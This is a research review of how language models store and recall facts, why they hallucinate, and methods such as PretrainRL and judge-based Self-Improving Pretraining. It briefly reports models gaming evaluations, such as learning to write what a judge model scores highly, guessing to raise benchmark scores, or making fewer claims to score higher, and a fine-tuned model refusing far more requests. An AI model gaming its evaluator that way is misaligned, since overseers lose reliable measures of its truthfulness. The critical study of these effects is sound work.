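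Smaller models store fewer facts: the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of them, and the 27-billion-parameter version failed to store 23%. Most experiments on training for recall use models in or near this size range, where failures to store facts and failures to retrieve stored facts are both common.

### Teaching new facts in fine-tuning

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that using fine-tuning to fill gaps left by pretraining can damage what a model already knows. They asked a base model, PaLM 2-S, each question many times with ten different sets of examples, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of the same size with different shares of unknown facts.

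The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to give answers it already knew. Accuracy on other questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when the model had fitted most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. After that it fell. A linear formula described the pattern well:

Accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (N_known / N) − 8.3 · (N_unknown / N)

N is the number of training examples, and N_known and N_unknown count the examples of each kind that the model has fitted so far. If half of the examples are unknown, a model that has fitted the known half should lose 8.3 × 0.5 = 4.15 points when it fits the rest. In the experiment, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. The damage was worse when every training example was unknown. On test facts that the base model had always answered correctly, accuracy fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

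Stopping training early or removing the unknown examples avoided most of the harm. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown examples with "I don't know". This made the model more truthful but did not improve its recall. It answered only 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right, so it answered 36.3% of all questions correctly, compared with 43.0% for the model that always answered.

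*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports similar damage in small models trained on synthetic biographies. Fine-tuning on biographies of new people erased much of the models' knowledge about the original people within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies only partly prevented this.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that unknown examples teach the model a general habit of giving answers that its own knowledge doesn't support. In their experiments the harm also spread to kinds of question that were absent from the fine-tuning data, which fits that explanation. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, argue instead that new facts overwrite old ones about things with similar names.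 They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model the countries of invented places, some with plausible names such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena) and others with random codes for names. Learning a million facts about the plausibly named places lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, whereas facts about the places with random codes lowered it by at most 4 points at any scale.

Their explanation treats the model as a memory in which every subject has a vector k, its key, and every answer has an output direction u. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes the score of answer y for Milan by

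δ_y = η ⟨u_y, u_Greece − ū⟩ · ⟨k_Bergadena, k_Milan⟩

Here η is the learning rate, ū is the average output direction under the model's current prediction, and ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product. The last factor measures how much the two keys overlap. If the keys are unrelated, it is close to zero and the model still places Milan in Italy. In a follow-up with 10,000 facts, Kaplan and colleagues replaced one or two tokens of each plausible name with pieces of random code. Forgetting rose with the overlap, from 2.1 points for pure codes to 3.8 for names with two tokens replaced, 7.2 for names with one replaced, and 10.3 for full names.

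This is good evidence for interference, but it doesn't rule out a habit of guessing. A model could learn to guess about odd-looking codes without starting to guess about real cities, and the more a name looks like a code, the less the habit should spread to them.

The interference account led to a better remedy. Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, which penalizes the model for moving away from the predictions of a lightly fine-tuned copy of itself. In their main experiment, with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's score on other known facts by about 15 points. With the penalty, the score fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. A model can therefore learn facts after pretraining without most of this damage.

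Other researchers leave out of fine-tuning the facts that the base model doesn't already know. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) broke example answers into single claims, tested whether the base model could recall each one, and rewrote the answers without the claims it couldn't recall. They then asked versions of Qwen3-4B fine-tuned on the original or rewritten answers for biographies of 500 people. Wikipedia supported 36.0% of the claims from the model trained on the original answers and 56.2% from the model trained on the rewritten ones. But the model trained on rewritten answers refused 252 requests, compared with 4 for the other model, and made only 2,561 supported claims, compared with 5,061.

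In a more controlled test, Becker and colleagues kept the prompts and the number of refusals in the training data fixed. When the base model already knew all the factual claims in the training answers, 51.8% of the claims it made about people after training were supported. The figure was 39.5% when it knew half of them and 39.1% when it knew none. These results don't appear to follow the linear trend that Gekhman and colleagues found. A few unfamiliar claims may cause most of the harm in long answers, although the answers in the three training sets also differed in length.

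The source of the training text can matter more than its accuracy. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared two ways of teaching Mistral 7B to write biographies. After training on text from Wikipedia, 54.9% of the model's claims were supported. After training on its own writing, filtered by a classifier that predicted from the model's internal state whether a claim was true, 76.6% were supported. Refusal rates and length hardly differed. Methods of this kind help a model state what it already knows, but they don't add knowledge it lacks.

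### How frequent facts crowd out rare ones

In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), mostly at Alibaba, try to close those gaps by changing the base model itself. They attribute many factual errors to the uneven frequency of facts in pretraining text. They represent a fact as a subject s, a relation p and an object o, such as (Paris, capital of, France), and argue that when one object appears very often with a relation, the model starts to predict that object from the relation alone.

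Their example is a body of text that contains "Brand A shoes are red" 1,000 times as often as "Brand B shoes are blue". Take 1,000 sentences of the first kind and one of the second. A model that ignores the brand does best by giving red a probability of 1,000/1,001, or 0.999, and blue 0.001. Its total loss on the colour word is

−1,000 · log 0.999 − log 0.001 ≈ 1.0 + 6.9 = 7.9

or 0.0079 per sentence. A model that uses the brand can bring this to zero, so learning the difference between the brands saves 0.0079 per sentence. If the two sentences were equally common, ignoring the brand would cost log 2 = 0.693 per sentence, and the saving would be about 88 times as large. Asked about Brand B, the model with the shortcut answers "red" with 99.9% confidence.

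Training also stalls once the model has learned the shortcut. Each red sentence lowers the probability of blue very slightly, and the single blue sentence raises it sharply. These effects cancel over the whole set, so the model's predictions stay the same until it begins to use the brand.

Even so, the shortcut is not the best solution. Liu and colleagues write the training objective as a frequency-weighted sum of probabilities, without the logarithms, so ignoring Brand B seems to barely affect it. In the real loss, the one sentence about Brand B accounts for 6.9 of the total 7.9. A model with enough capacity and training would learn both brands. Imbalance makes rare facts slow to learn, but the next-token loss doesn't force the model to get them wrong.

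Experiments support the crowding effect. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) fine-tuned five models on deliberately unbalanced data. Errors became more common as the imbalance grew, in every task. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) fits the error rate with

R(P) = α log(P / P_c)

where P is how much more common the dominant knowledge is, and α and P_c are constants. Each tenfold increase in imbalance therefore adds the same amount to the error rate. Both papers found higher error rates in larger models. Larger models still know more rare facts overall, as the base Qwen3 models in the PretrainRL experiments show, so size seems to bring wider knowledge along with a stronger pull towards the common answer.

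But imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because Zucchet and colleagues found that learning paused even when every person appeared equally often. Their models first learned how common each answer was, then stopped improving for a while, and only then connected answers to particular people. Moderate imbalance shortened the pause, because the people who appeared often helped the model develop the attention patterns it needs to look up facts. The imbalance then slowed learning about people who appeared rarely. The best schedule they tried started with a subset of people, then moved to an even mix of everyone.

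### Lowering the favourite wrong answers

PretrainRL first finds the wrong answers that crowd out the right ones. It asks the base model questions and collects the most likely answers by beam search, which extends many partial answers at once and keeps the most probable. For each type of question, such as "Who was the composer of …?", the researchers list the 20 most frequent wrong answers. They then pair the right answer to each question with five wrong ones drawn at random from that list. A wrong answer may therefore be a composer the model favours in general, not one it favours for the film in the question.

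Training uses two losses together:

L = L_DPO + λ L_CT

L_DPO is the DPO loss, with the right answer preferred and the wrong one rejected. L_CT is the ordinary next-token loss on the question followed by the right answer, and λ sets its weight. Liu and colleagues say the aim is to remove the bias first and then learn, but training applies both terms at the same time.

In the shoe example, the model starts by giving the preferred answer, "blue", a probability of 0.001 and the rejected answer, "red", a probability of 0.999. If training brings both to 0.5, the odds of "blue" against "red" rise by a factor of 1,000. With β = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.406. Because β is small, the pair still has about a third of its maximum weight, so training continues to raise the probability of "blue" relative to "red".

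The DPO loss depends only on the odds between the two answers, so it would be the same if the probabilities of "blue" and "red" had both fallen to 0.0001. The next-token term prevents such a fall because its loss on "blue" rises from 0.693 at a probability of 0.5 to 9.21 at 0.0001.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on base models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. One of their three test sets was PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts from Wikidata. The table shows the share of PopQA questions each model answered correctly.

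| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.05% | 16.32% | 23.66% |
| DPO only | 9.67% | 13.08% | 15.68% |
| Next-token loss only | 29.97% | 38.53% | 13.40% |
| Both (PretrainRL) | 37.69% | 48.61% | 50.16% |

The largest model tested, Qwen3-14B, rose from 19.41% to 63.44%. The team checked general benchmarks only for the 4-billion-parameter version, which lost some performance on them.

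DPO alone seems to have failed in roughly the way the shoe example suggests. In Qwen3-4B, the share of questions with the right answer among the 50 most likely answers fell from 31.60% to 18.06%. However, DPO alone raised accuracy on a second set of Wikidata facts from 20.65% to 33.84%. Many of the answers in that set are colours, shapes or materials. When there are few possible answers, making the wrong ones less likely leaves more probability for the right one.

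In both Qwen3 models in the table, ordinary next-token training on the right answers alone produced 69% of the full gain on PopQA. The same training unexpectedly lowered Llama 3's accuracy from 23.66% to 13.40%. All the methods shared one set of training settings, which may have suited next-token training badly, so the exact advantage of adding DPO is uncertain.

The choice of wrong answers matters too. When Liu and colleagues drew them from the most popular answers in the dataset instead of the model's own favourites, Qwen3-4B reached only 24.75%, less than with no wrong answers at all. (The untrained scores listed beside that comparison belong to a different test set.)

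### Recall, or learning the test?

The main weakness of these results is that the models appear to have trained on the questions used to test them. Liu and colleagues describe running the base model on PopQA, building training pairs from its questions, repeating those questions three times in training, and then evaluating on PopQA. They mention no held-out questions. Allen-Zhu and Li, by contrast, tested their models only on people whose questions had not appeared in training.

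PretrainRL therefore shows that a model learns a list of about 12,500 answers better when training also lowers the probability of the wrong answers it is most likely to give. It doesn't show that the model makes fewer false statements about anything outside the list. Even on the list, the trained Qwen3-4B got 62% of the questions wrong. PretrainRL models beat several larger commercial models on PopQA, but this comparison isn't informative because the team trained only its own models on the answers.

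The paper's figures suggest that much of the gain was new learning, although the paper also presents the method as bringing out knowledge that the model already holds. Before training, the right answer was among Qwen3-14B's 50 most likely answers for 41.57% of questions, and after training the model answered 63.44% correctly. So for at least a fifth of the questions, training produced a right answer that had not been among the first 50. Some of those facts may have been stored more deeply, as Calderon and colleagues found in larger models, but the experiment doesn't separate them from facts the model had never learned.

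One of the paper's examples has a similar problem. For "What is Yungay the capital of?", the right answer, Yungay Province, ranked 29th with a probability of about 10⁻³³. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model retains some memory of the fact, but a model could also produce this answer by repeating the name in the question and adding a common word for a region.

If the new facts were mostly unknown to the model, the work on fine-tuning gives a reason to check whether the model still recalls the old ones. The paper reports only overall accuracy, so gains on some facts could hide losses on others. It also uses only one question template for each relation. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed varied wordings of a fact before they could recall it in a new form, so the PretrainRL models may do worse when a user phrases the question differently.

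PretrainRL is a form of continued pretraining that makes one pass over questions and answers resembling fine-tuning data. Liu and colleagues say the method belongs at this stage because post-training makes a model's knowledge rigid. But when they applied it to the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, PopQA accuracy rose from 10.70% to 33.21%, a gain of 22.5 points compared with 24.6 for the base model. The base model also reached higher final accuracy on the Wikidata facts (46.20% versus 41.59%), with a similarly small difference in the gains. Starting from a base model therefore helps a little, but most of the benefit is still available after instruction tuning.

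The wrong answers come from lists shared by every question of the same type, so making those answers less likely should also help with questions that the model never trained on. Liu and colleagues could check this by training on half of the composers in PopQA and testing on the other half. If accuracy also rose on the second half, especially on questions where the right answer was already among the model's 50 most likely, then removing the bias would have uncovered knowledge that the model already had.

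## Truthfulness: why predicting text produces falsehoods, and training with a judge

A model that recalled its training text perfectly would still repeat falsehoods, because some of that text is false. The text also omits most facts about most people, and a model that has learned to write like its sources will guess at those facts in the same confident style. Training on the next-token loss produces both kinds of falsehood, repeated and invented, and fixing one may not fix the other.

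### Imitated falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that the training text makes likely. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 repeated the superstition that you get seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered only that you smash a mirror.

The team wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, on subjects from health and law to conspiracy theories. They tested a first batch on the largest GPT-3 and dropped the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" was truthful. The team scored informativeness separately.

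The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged careful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. The gap was wider for answers that were both true and informative, at 21% against 87%. Larger models were also usually less truthful than smaller ones from the same family, as one would expect if the errors came from imitation, since a larger model fits its training text, including the myths, more closely. Larger models did better on questions with the same wording but no misconception behind them, so the wording doesn't explain the trend.

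These scores no longer measure what current AI systems can do. Post-training removes many common misconceptions, and the questions and reference answers have been public for five years, so newer models may have been trained on them. Researchers still use two multiple-choice versions on base models because nobody has to grade the answers. MC1 is the share of questions on which the model gives its highest probability to the one true answer offered. MC2 is the share of its probability that goes to true answers. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) reports an MC1 score of 22.4% for a Llama 2 base model with 1.4 billion parameters and 28.2% for the newer Llama 3.1 8B. The larger model no longer does worse, although the two differ in more than size, and both get most of the questions wrong.

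More pretraining doesn't reliably help either. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test in which the model first sees claims that are obviously true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", and then judges common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. As pretraining went on, models moved back and forth between tracking what is true and what sounds true.

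### Why clean text is not enough

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a base model would be expected to make errors even if its training text contained no false statements. The idea is that a model that writes only true statements could also be used to tell true statements from false ones, so writing them is at least as hard as classifying them. They generalized a bound from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

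A set of plausible strings consists of valid strings V and errors E. The training distribution p contains only valid strings. The trained model p̂ has an error rate err = p̂(E), the probability that it writes an error.

Now set a classification test. Half of its examples come from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. The language model can take this test without further training, by calling a string valid if p̂(x) > 1/|E| and an error otherwise, where |E| is the number of errors. Let err_iiv be the share of examples that it classifies wrongly ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid"). Then

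err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

where δ measures miscalibration at the threshold. It is the difference between the total probability that p̂ and p give to the strings above the threshold.

The proof deals with the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately:

- **Errors that it calls valid.** Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. To pass the threshold, it needs a probability above 1/|E| in the model, which is twice as much. These strings therefore add at least twice as much to err as they add to err_iiv.
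- **Valid strings that it calls errors.** Let B be the set of all strings at or below the threshold. The valid strings in B make up p(B)/2 of the test, so doubling this part of err_iiv gives p(B). The model's own probability for B differs from p(B) by only δ. But the valid strings in B can hold little of that probability, because there are at most |V| of them and each has at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least p(B) − |V|/|E| − δ, must fall on errors.

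Adding the two parts gives the bound.

For 1,000 people whose birthdays a model doesn't know, there are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors. The model gives each of the 365,000 statements the same probability, 1/365,000, which is just below the threshold of 1/364,000. It therefore classifies every statement as an error and gets half of the test wrong, so err_iiv = 0.5. No statement's probability is above the threshold, so δ = 0. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 = 99.7%, and the model's guesses are wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%. If the model could classify every statement correctly, err_iiv would be zero and the bound would not imply any errors.

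The bound is informative only when δ is small, and training on next-token loss tends to make it small. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the strings above the threshold, multiplying all their probabilities by one constant would lower the loss. Training should make such a simple correction.

### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by reading them. To estimate how many it has missed, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose there are ten statements about birthdays, with five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one each about two obscure people. The share of statements about someone mentioned only once, called the singleton rate (sr), is 2/10. If we remove one statement at random, there is also a 2/10 chance that it is about someone the other nine don't mention. The singleton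 rate therefore estimates how often the next statement will be about somebody new.

A calibrated model writes about new people roughly as often as its sources do. If the sources always give a date, the model also gives one, which is wrong 364 times in 365. With a singleton rate of 20%, the model's error rate is about 0.2 × 364/365 = 19.9%.

The full theorem adds corrections for chance. With a probability of at least 99%,

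err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training statements and |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to each question, here 364. With 100 million statements and a singleton rate of 20%, the bound is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 18.0%, minus δ. With one million statements it is only 7.7%, because the correction for chance is much larger. Kalai and colleagues' rule of thumb, that a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of them appear once, therefore holds only approximately and for large bodies of text.

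In the proof, the best calibrated model memorizes every birthday in its training text, including those it saw once, and errs only on people who never appeared. The rule therefore does not imply that models get facts wrong if they have seen them only once. Real models may do worse than the model in the proof, as Allen-Zhu and Li's did when each person had only one biography.

The theorem also allows a model to avoid errors, because "I don't know" counts as a valid answer. A model that always gave this answer would make no errors, and neither would a program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and declined the rest. Such systems would be badly calibrated as measured by δ, because their output would no longer resemble their sources. A developer could also add training text that expresses ignorance about obscure people, which would lower the singleton rate. But a model that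 has learned to say "I don't know" may also say it about facts it could have recalled, as happened when Gekhman and colleagues taught a model to say it through fine-tuning.

Post-training tends to make models more confident in wrong answers, as the comparisons of base and finished models showed, although it could in principle teach them to decline only when they are unsure. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

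"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and declining to answer scores 0. If a model is 80% sure, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it should decline. If it is 95% sure, its expected score is 0.5, so it should answer.

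### When true and false text are mixed

Real training text contains contradictions, and it matters which side a model ends up on. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The study's main measure was

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(false_i)]

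where the sum covers every wrong solution that the program generating the errors could have written for that problem. A model that merely copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%. When all the errors of one type followed the same false rule, it scored 48.8%, and most of the shortfall from 50% came from the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. So the next-token loss modestly favored correct solutions over random errors, but not over errors that followed a consistent rule. A popular misconception resembles a consistent rule, since the same mistake appears in thousands of documents. Krestnikov found one exception that he could not explain. When a false rule corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution, the model still favored the correct solutions, scoring 55.6%.

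Most studies test this by comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer, which exaggerates the advantage of truth. If an error can take four forms, a model that copies frequencies may give a probability of 0.5 to the correct answer and 0.125 to each wrong one. The correct answer then wins every comparison, even though the model doesn't favour truth. On a test of this kind, Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter model appeared to prefer the correct solution 87.4% of the time.

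A model can nevertheless develop an internal signal of truth. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on text in which true statements appear near true ones and false statements near false ones. In such text, recognizing that one statement is false helps to predict the next. The model first memorized individual facts and, much later in training, began to separate true statements from false ones in its internal state. The team found a similar pattern in ordinary pretrained models. But the next-token loss rewards the model for using this signal to continue a false document with more falsehoods, so the signal alone doesn't make its answers true.

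False documents can change a model's answers much more than its decisions. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents about capital cities and compared them with models trained on matching true ones. At a dose of 1,000, the models gave the false answer to direct questions 95.8–100% of the time. In a card game that depended on the same facts, false choices rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Most tests of truthfulness ask direct questions, so their results may be a poor guide to the decisions a model makes with the same information.

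### Marking where text comes from

A reader trusts an encyclopedia more than an anonymous post. A model usually can't make this distinction directly, because developers remove source information before training. *The SMeL Test* (2025) argues that models must therefore tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style. Several groups have tried training models with the source information included.

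The simplest method puts a document's web address in front of its text. According to *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 33% less data matched the average benchmark performance of an ordinary model. The last 10% of training omitted the addresses so that the model would also work without them. Tests with scrambled addresses indicated that the addresses help mainly by grouping documents from the same source.

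Grouping can determine which of several valid answers a question calls for. *MAPLE* (2026) reports a modest but consistent benefit from keeping the source of news text when the right answer depends on the place. An address doesn't show which sources are reliable, but a reliability label might. According to *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), Allen-Zhu and Li found in experiments on synthetic data that adding a special token to high-credibility text can help.

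Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) showed, using synthetic grammars, that models trained with labels were worse at identifying the kind of text from a short prompt, though they did better when the prompt was long. This weakness would matter in an assistant because many users' questions are short and unlabeled. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, avoided the problem by having the user state the reliability they want and fine-tuning the model to respect it.

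### Rewarding true continuations

Meta's Self-Improving Pretraining, released in January 2026, changes the loss instead. Tan and colleagues split each document into a prefix and the next 128 tokens, called the suffix. Ordinary pretraining raises the probability of the suffix whatever it contains. In the new method, a model that has already been post-trained helps choose what the model in training learns from.

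There are up to three kinds of candidate: the original suffix, a version rewritten by the finished model, and rollouts from the model in training. A judge model scores the candidates, and the training step applies the DPO loss with the highest-scoring one as the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected answer. This is called online DPO because the rollouts come from the current model throughout training, whereas ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of answers.

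For factuality, the team used 16 rollouts for each prefix and no rewriter. The judge, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, received the prefix, the original suffix and one rollout, and scored the rollout 1 for no hallucination, 0.5 for a possible one and 0 for a definite one. It also compared the rollouts in pairs for quality, and the team added each rollout's average result to its factuality score.

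An invented example with three rollouts shows how the two scores interact:

| Rollout | Factuality | Comparisons won | Quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: accurate but clumsy | 1 | 0 of 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| B: fluent, with a doubtful claim | 0.5 | 2 of 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| C: readable but plainly false | 0 | 1 of 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Training would raise the probability of B relative to C without using A, the only fully accurate rollout. Under the quality prompt, the judge should consider accuracy only if both continuations are coherent, so good writing can outweigh truth. The team still had a reason to include quality, because a model rewarded only for avoiding false statements could learn to write nothing meaningful.

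For safety, the method also used a rewriter, a Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned to copy safe suffixes and replace unsafe ones. The rewriter left the prefix unchanged, so the model being trained still received unsafe text as input and learned to continue it safely. But the best safety run didn't use rewrites, and its candidates were 16 rollouts and the original suffix. A second fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B judged the candidates.

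### Results for a 1.4-billion-parameter model

In most runs, Tan and colleagues continued pretraining the finished 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model for 2,000 steps. They used SlimPajama, a filtered collection of mostly web text, for quality and factuality. They used passages from the less filtered RedPajama, selected to include unsafe content, for safety.

| Further training | Factuality | Safety | Standard benchmarks | Quality (win rate) |
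|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 76.9 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| Next-token, SlimPajama | 44.0 | 77.0 | 46.8 | 49.0 |
| Judge rewards quality | 43.6 | 84.9 | 50.8 | 86.3 |
| Judge rewards factuality and quality | 57.6 | 85.1 | 50.5 | 84.0 |
| Next-token, RedPajama | 40.8 | 75.5 | 47.9 | 54.5 |
| Judge rewards safety and quality | 38.0 | 91.1 | 49.1 | 73.6 |

The quality column shows how often the judge preferred a model's continuation of ordinary text to the original base model's. The base model scores 50 by definition.

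Only the factuality reward substantially raised the factuality score. Rewarding quality alone left it about the same as ordinary training did, and training for safety lowered it from 42.3 to 38.0. The safety score, however, rose by 8 points when the judge rewarded quality alone, more than half of the 14.2 points gained from safety training. Much of the safety score may therefore reflect the general quality of the writing, at least in a model this small.

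Using more rollouts also raised factuality substantially. With two rollouts for each prefix, it was 46.2, a little above ordinary training. It rose to 48.8 with four, 56.9 with eight and 57.6 with sixteen. More rollouts make it more likely that at least one is accurate and another clearly false, which gives a more informative pair for the DPO loss.

The judge was also essential for keeping the model's output coherent. Training on single rollouts without scoring them made the model collapse into meaningless strings of words and symbols. Its safety score was 99.5, the highest in the study, but its score on standard benchmarks fell to 29.5 and its continuations almost never beat the base model's. A safety score is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of quality.

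That caution applies to the runs that started from random weights and trained for 21,000 steps. These runs tested only safety and quality. They also used a simpler rule, training on the highest-scoring candidate with the ordinary next-token loss.

| Training from scratch | Safety | Quality, ordinary text | Quality, unsafe text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original suffixes | 85.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Rewritten suffixes, no judge | 96.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
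| Judge picks original or rewrite | 96.4 | 5.3 | 25.8 |
| Judge picks rollout or rewrite | 97.5 | 32.4 | 12.1 |

Rewriting alone produced 11.5 of the 12.3 points of improvement in safety, so the judge contributed mainly to quality. The best of these models still usually lost to the Llama 2 base model, which was trained on far more text. The weakest had a higher safety score than that base model, 85.2 against 76.9, perhaps because incoherent text is seldom dangerous. These runs show that the method can work from the first step of training, but not that starting early produces a safer or more truthful model than adding the method at the end. No run from scratch tested factuality.

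### How much of the factuality gain is real?

The factuality score combines seven results, and GPT-OSS-120B graded five of them. It also assigned the rewards during training, so the trained model may partly have learned to write what this judge scores highly.

| Test | Base model | After factuality training | Graded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlimPajama continuations | 36.6 | 63.5 | GPT-OSS-120B |
| FActScore (biographies) | 50.0 | 69.3 | GPT-OSS-120B |
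| HaluEval, dialogue | 50.0 | 54.6 | GPT-OSS-120B |
| HaluEval, questions | 50.1 | 58.5 | GPT-OSS-120B |
| HaluEval, summaries | 50.0 | 84.7 | GPT-OSS-120B |
| TruthfulQA MC1 | 22.4 | 27.7 | Answer probabilities |
| TruthfulQA MC2 | 35.9 | 42.5 | Answer probabilities |

The five results scored by the judge rose by an average of 18.8 points, and the two from TruthfulQA by 6.0. The scales differ, so the comparison is rough. On FActScore and HaluEval, for example, the judge compares each answer with the base model's, so a score of 69.3 on FActScore doesn't mean that 69.3% of the claims are true.

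The TruthfulQA result is the best evidence of a real improvement because no judge was involved. On MC1, the trained model gets about 43 more of the 817 questions right, which is too many to put down to chance. The gain is still small, and the model gets 72% of the questions wrong.

The results for a larger model are another reason to doubt the combined factuality score. The Llama 3.1 8B base model beats the factuality-trained model on FActScore and both versions of TruthfulQA, and it is far ahead on standard benchmarks. Yet its combined score is 26.3, the lowest in the comparison, because it scores between 8 and 15 on the three HaluEval tests. Perhaps the judge marks it down for the form of its answers, since it is unlikely to have less factual knowledge than a model about a sixth of its size.

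The judge also makes mistakes. Tan and colleagues tested it on 200 SlimPajama passages with several versions of the prompt. With no reference text and the wording closest to that used in training, GPT-OSS-120B flagged definite hallucinations in 21% of the original suffixes. GPT-4o, which the team considered the best judge after checking examples by hand, flagged them in 2%. The two judges agreed 73% of the time on average when judging a model's continuations with the original suffix as a reference, which is why the team supplied the reference in training.

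But the reference brings back the problem of imitated falsehoods, because the prompt instructs the judge to assume that the reference, the original suffix, is accurate. If a web page repeats a myth, a rollout that repeats it will agree with the reference, and the judge can identify the error only by relying on its own knowledge. The method is therefore better suited to stopping a model from inventing details than to correcting errors that its sources share.

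The results also don't show how many claims the trained model still makes. In training, the judge doesn't penalize a continuation for being off-topic, and in the FActScore and HaluEval tests it is instructed not to penalize generic answers or missing details. A model could score higher by making fewer specific claims, as one of Becker and colleagues' models did. Counting the true and false claims in each continuation would show whether that happened here.

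The safety result is stronger in one respect, because different models gave the rewards and graded the tests. But the average hides a weak result on the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a set of requests that tests for both harmful answers and needless refusals. The share of safe continuations on those prompts rose only from 39.5% to 49.0%.

### The teacher and the bill

Self-Improving Pretraining needs a finished model before it can train a new one. In the factuality runs, the judge was about 86 times as large as the model it taught. Tan and colleagues argue that the gains are not simply distillation, meaning the transfer of a larger model's abilities to a smaller one, because the small safety-trained model scored 91.1 on safety and the Llama 3.1 8B base model scored only 71.0. But that base model had no safety training, and the safety judge started from its post-trained version, so the small model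 may still have learned its safe behaviour from the judge. A frontier developer would have only its own previous model as a teacher, and these experiments don't test whether a judge can improve a model as capable as itself.

Judging also takes a lot of compute, even though this training is only a short final stage for a very small model. The 16 rollouts for each prefix need 16 factuality judgements and, if the judge compares every pair once, 120 quality judgements. At 256 prefixes a step, a run of 2,000 steps needs about 70 million judgements from a 120-billion-parameter model, as well as a billion tokens of rollouts.

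Some of the computation can be avoided by comparing each rollout only with the original suffix. When the team tried this with eight rollouts, factuality fell slightly, from 56.9 to 55.7, but the quality win rate dropped from 83.1 to 64.2. Tan and colleagues accept that the method is slower than ordinary pretraining. They expect it to become worthwhile as computing power grows and developers run out of new text.

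In a later extension, the model also learns to write its own verdict after each continuation. The share of safe continuations rose to 94.6%, from 91.1% in the main safety run and 92.7% in another run of the original method. When the model wrote eight continuations and used its own verdicts to choose one, the share reached 98.2%. A small model can therefore do some of the judging itself after training. The team tested this on safety and on mathematical and scientific reasoning, where the right answer is known, but not on factual claims in ordinary text.

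### Does the gain survive post-training?

All the factuality and safety scores come from models that had not gone through post-training. The factuality run shows that training with a judge can make a base model's continuations more accurate by that judge's standards. It does not show that an assistant built on this model would be more truthful, because post-training could erase the advantage, as it erased much of the base models' calibration in Huang and colleagues' study. The same rewards might also work just as well during post-training, but Tan and colleagues did not test this.

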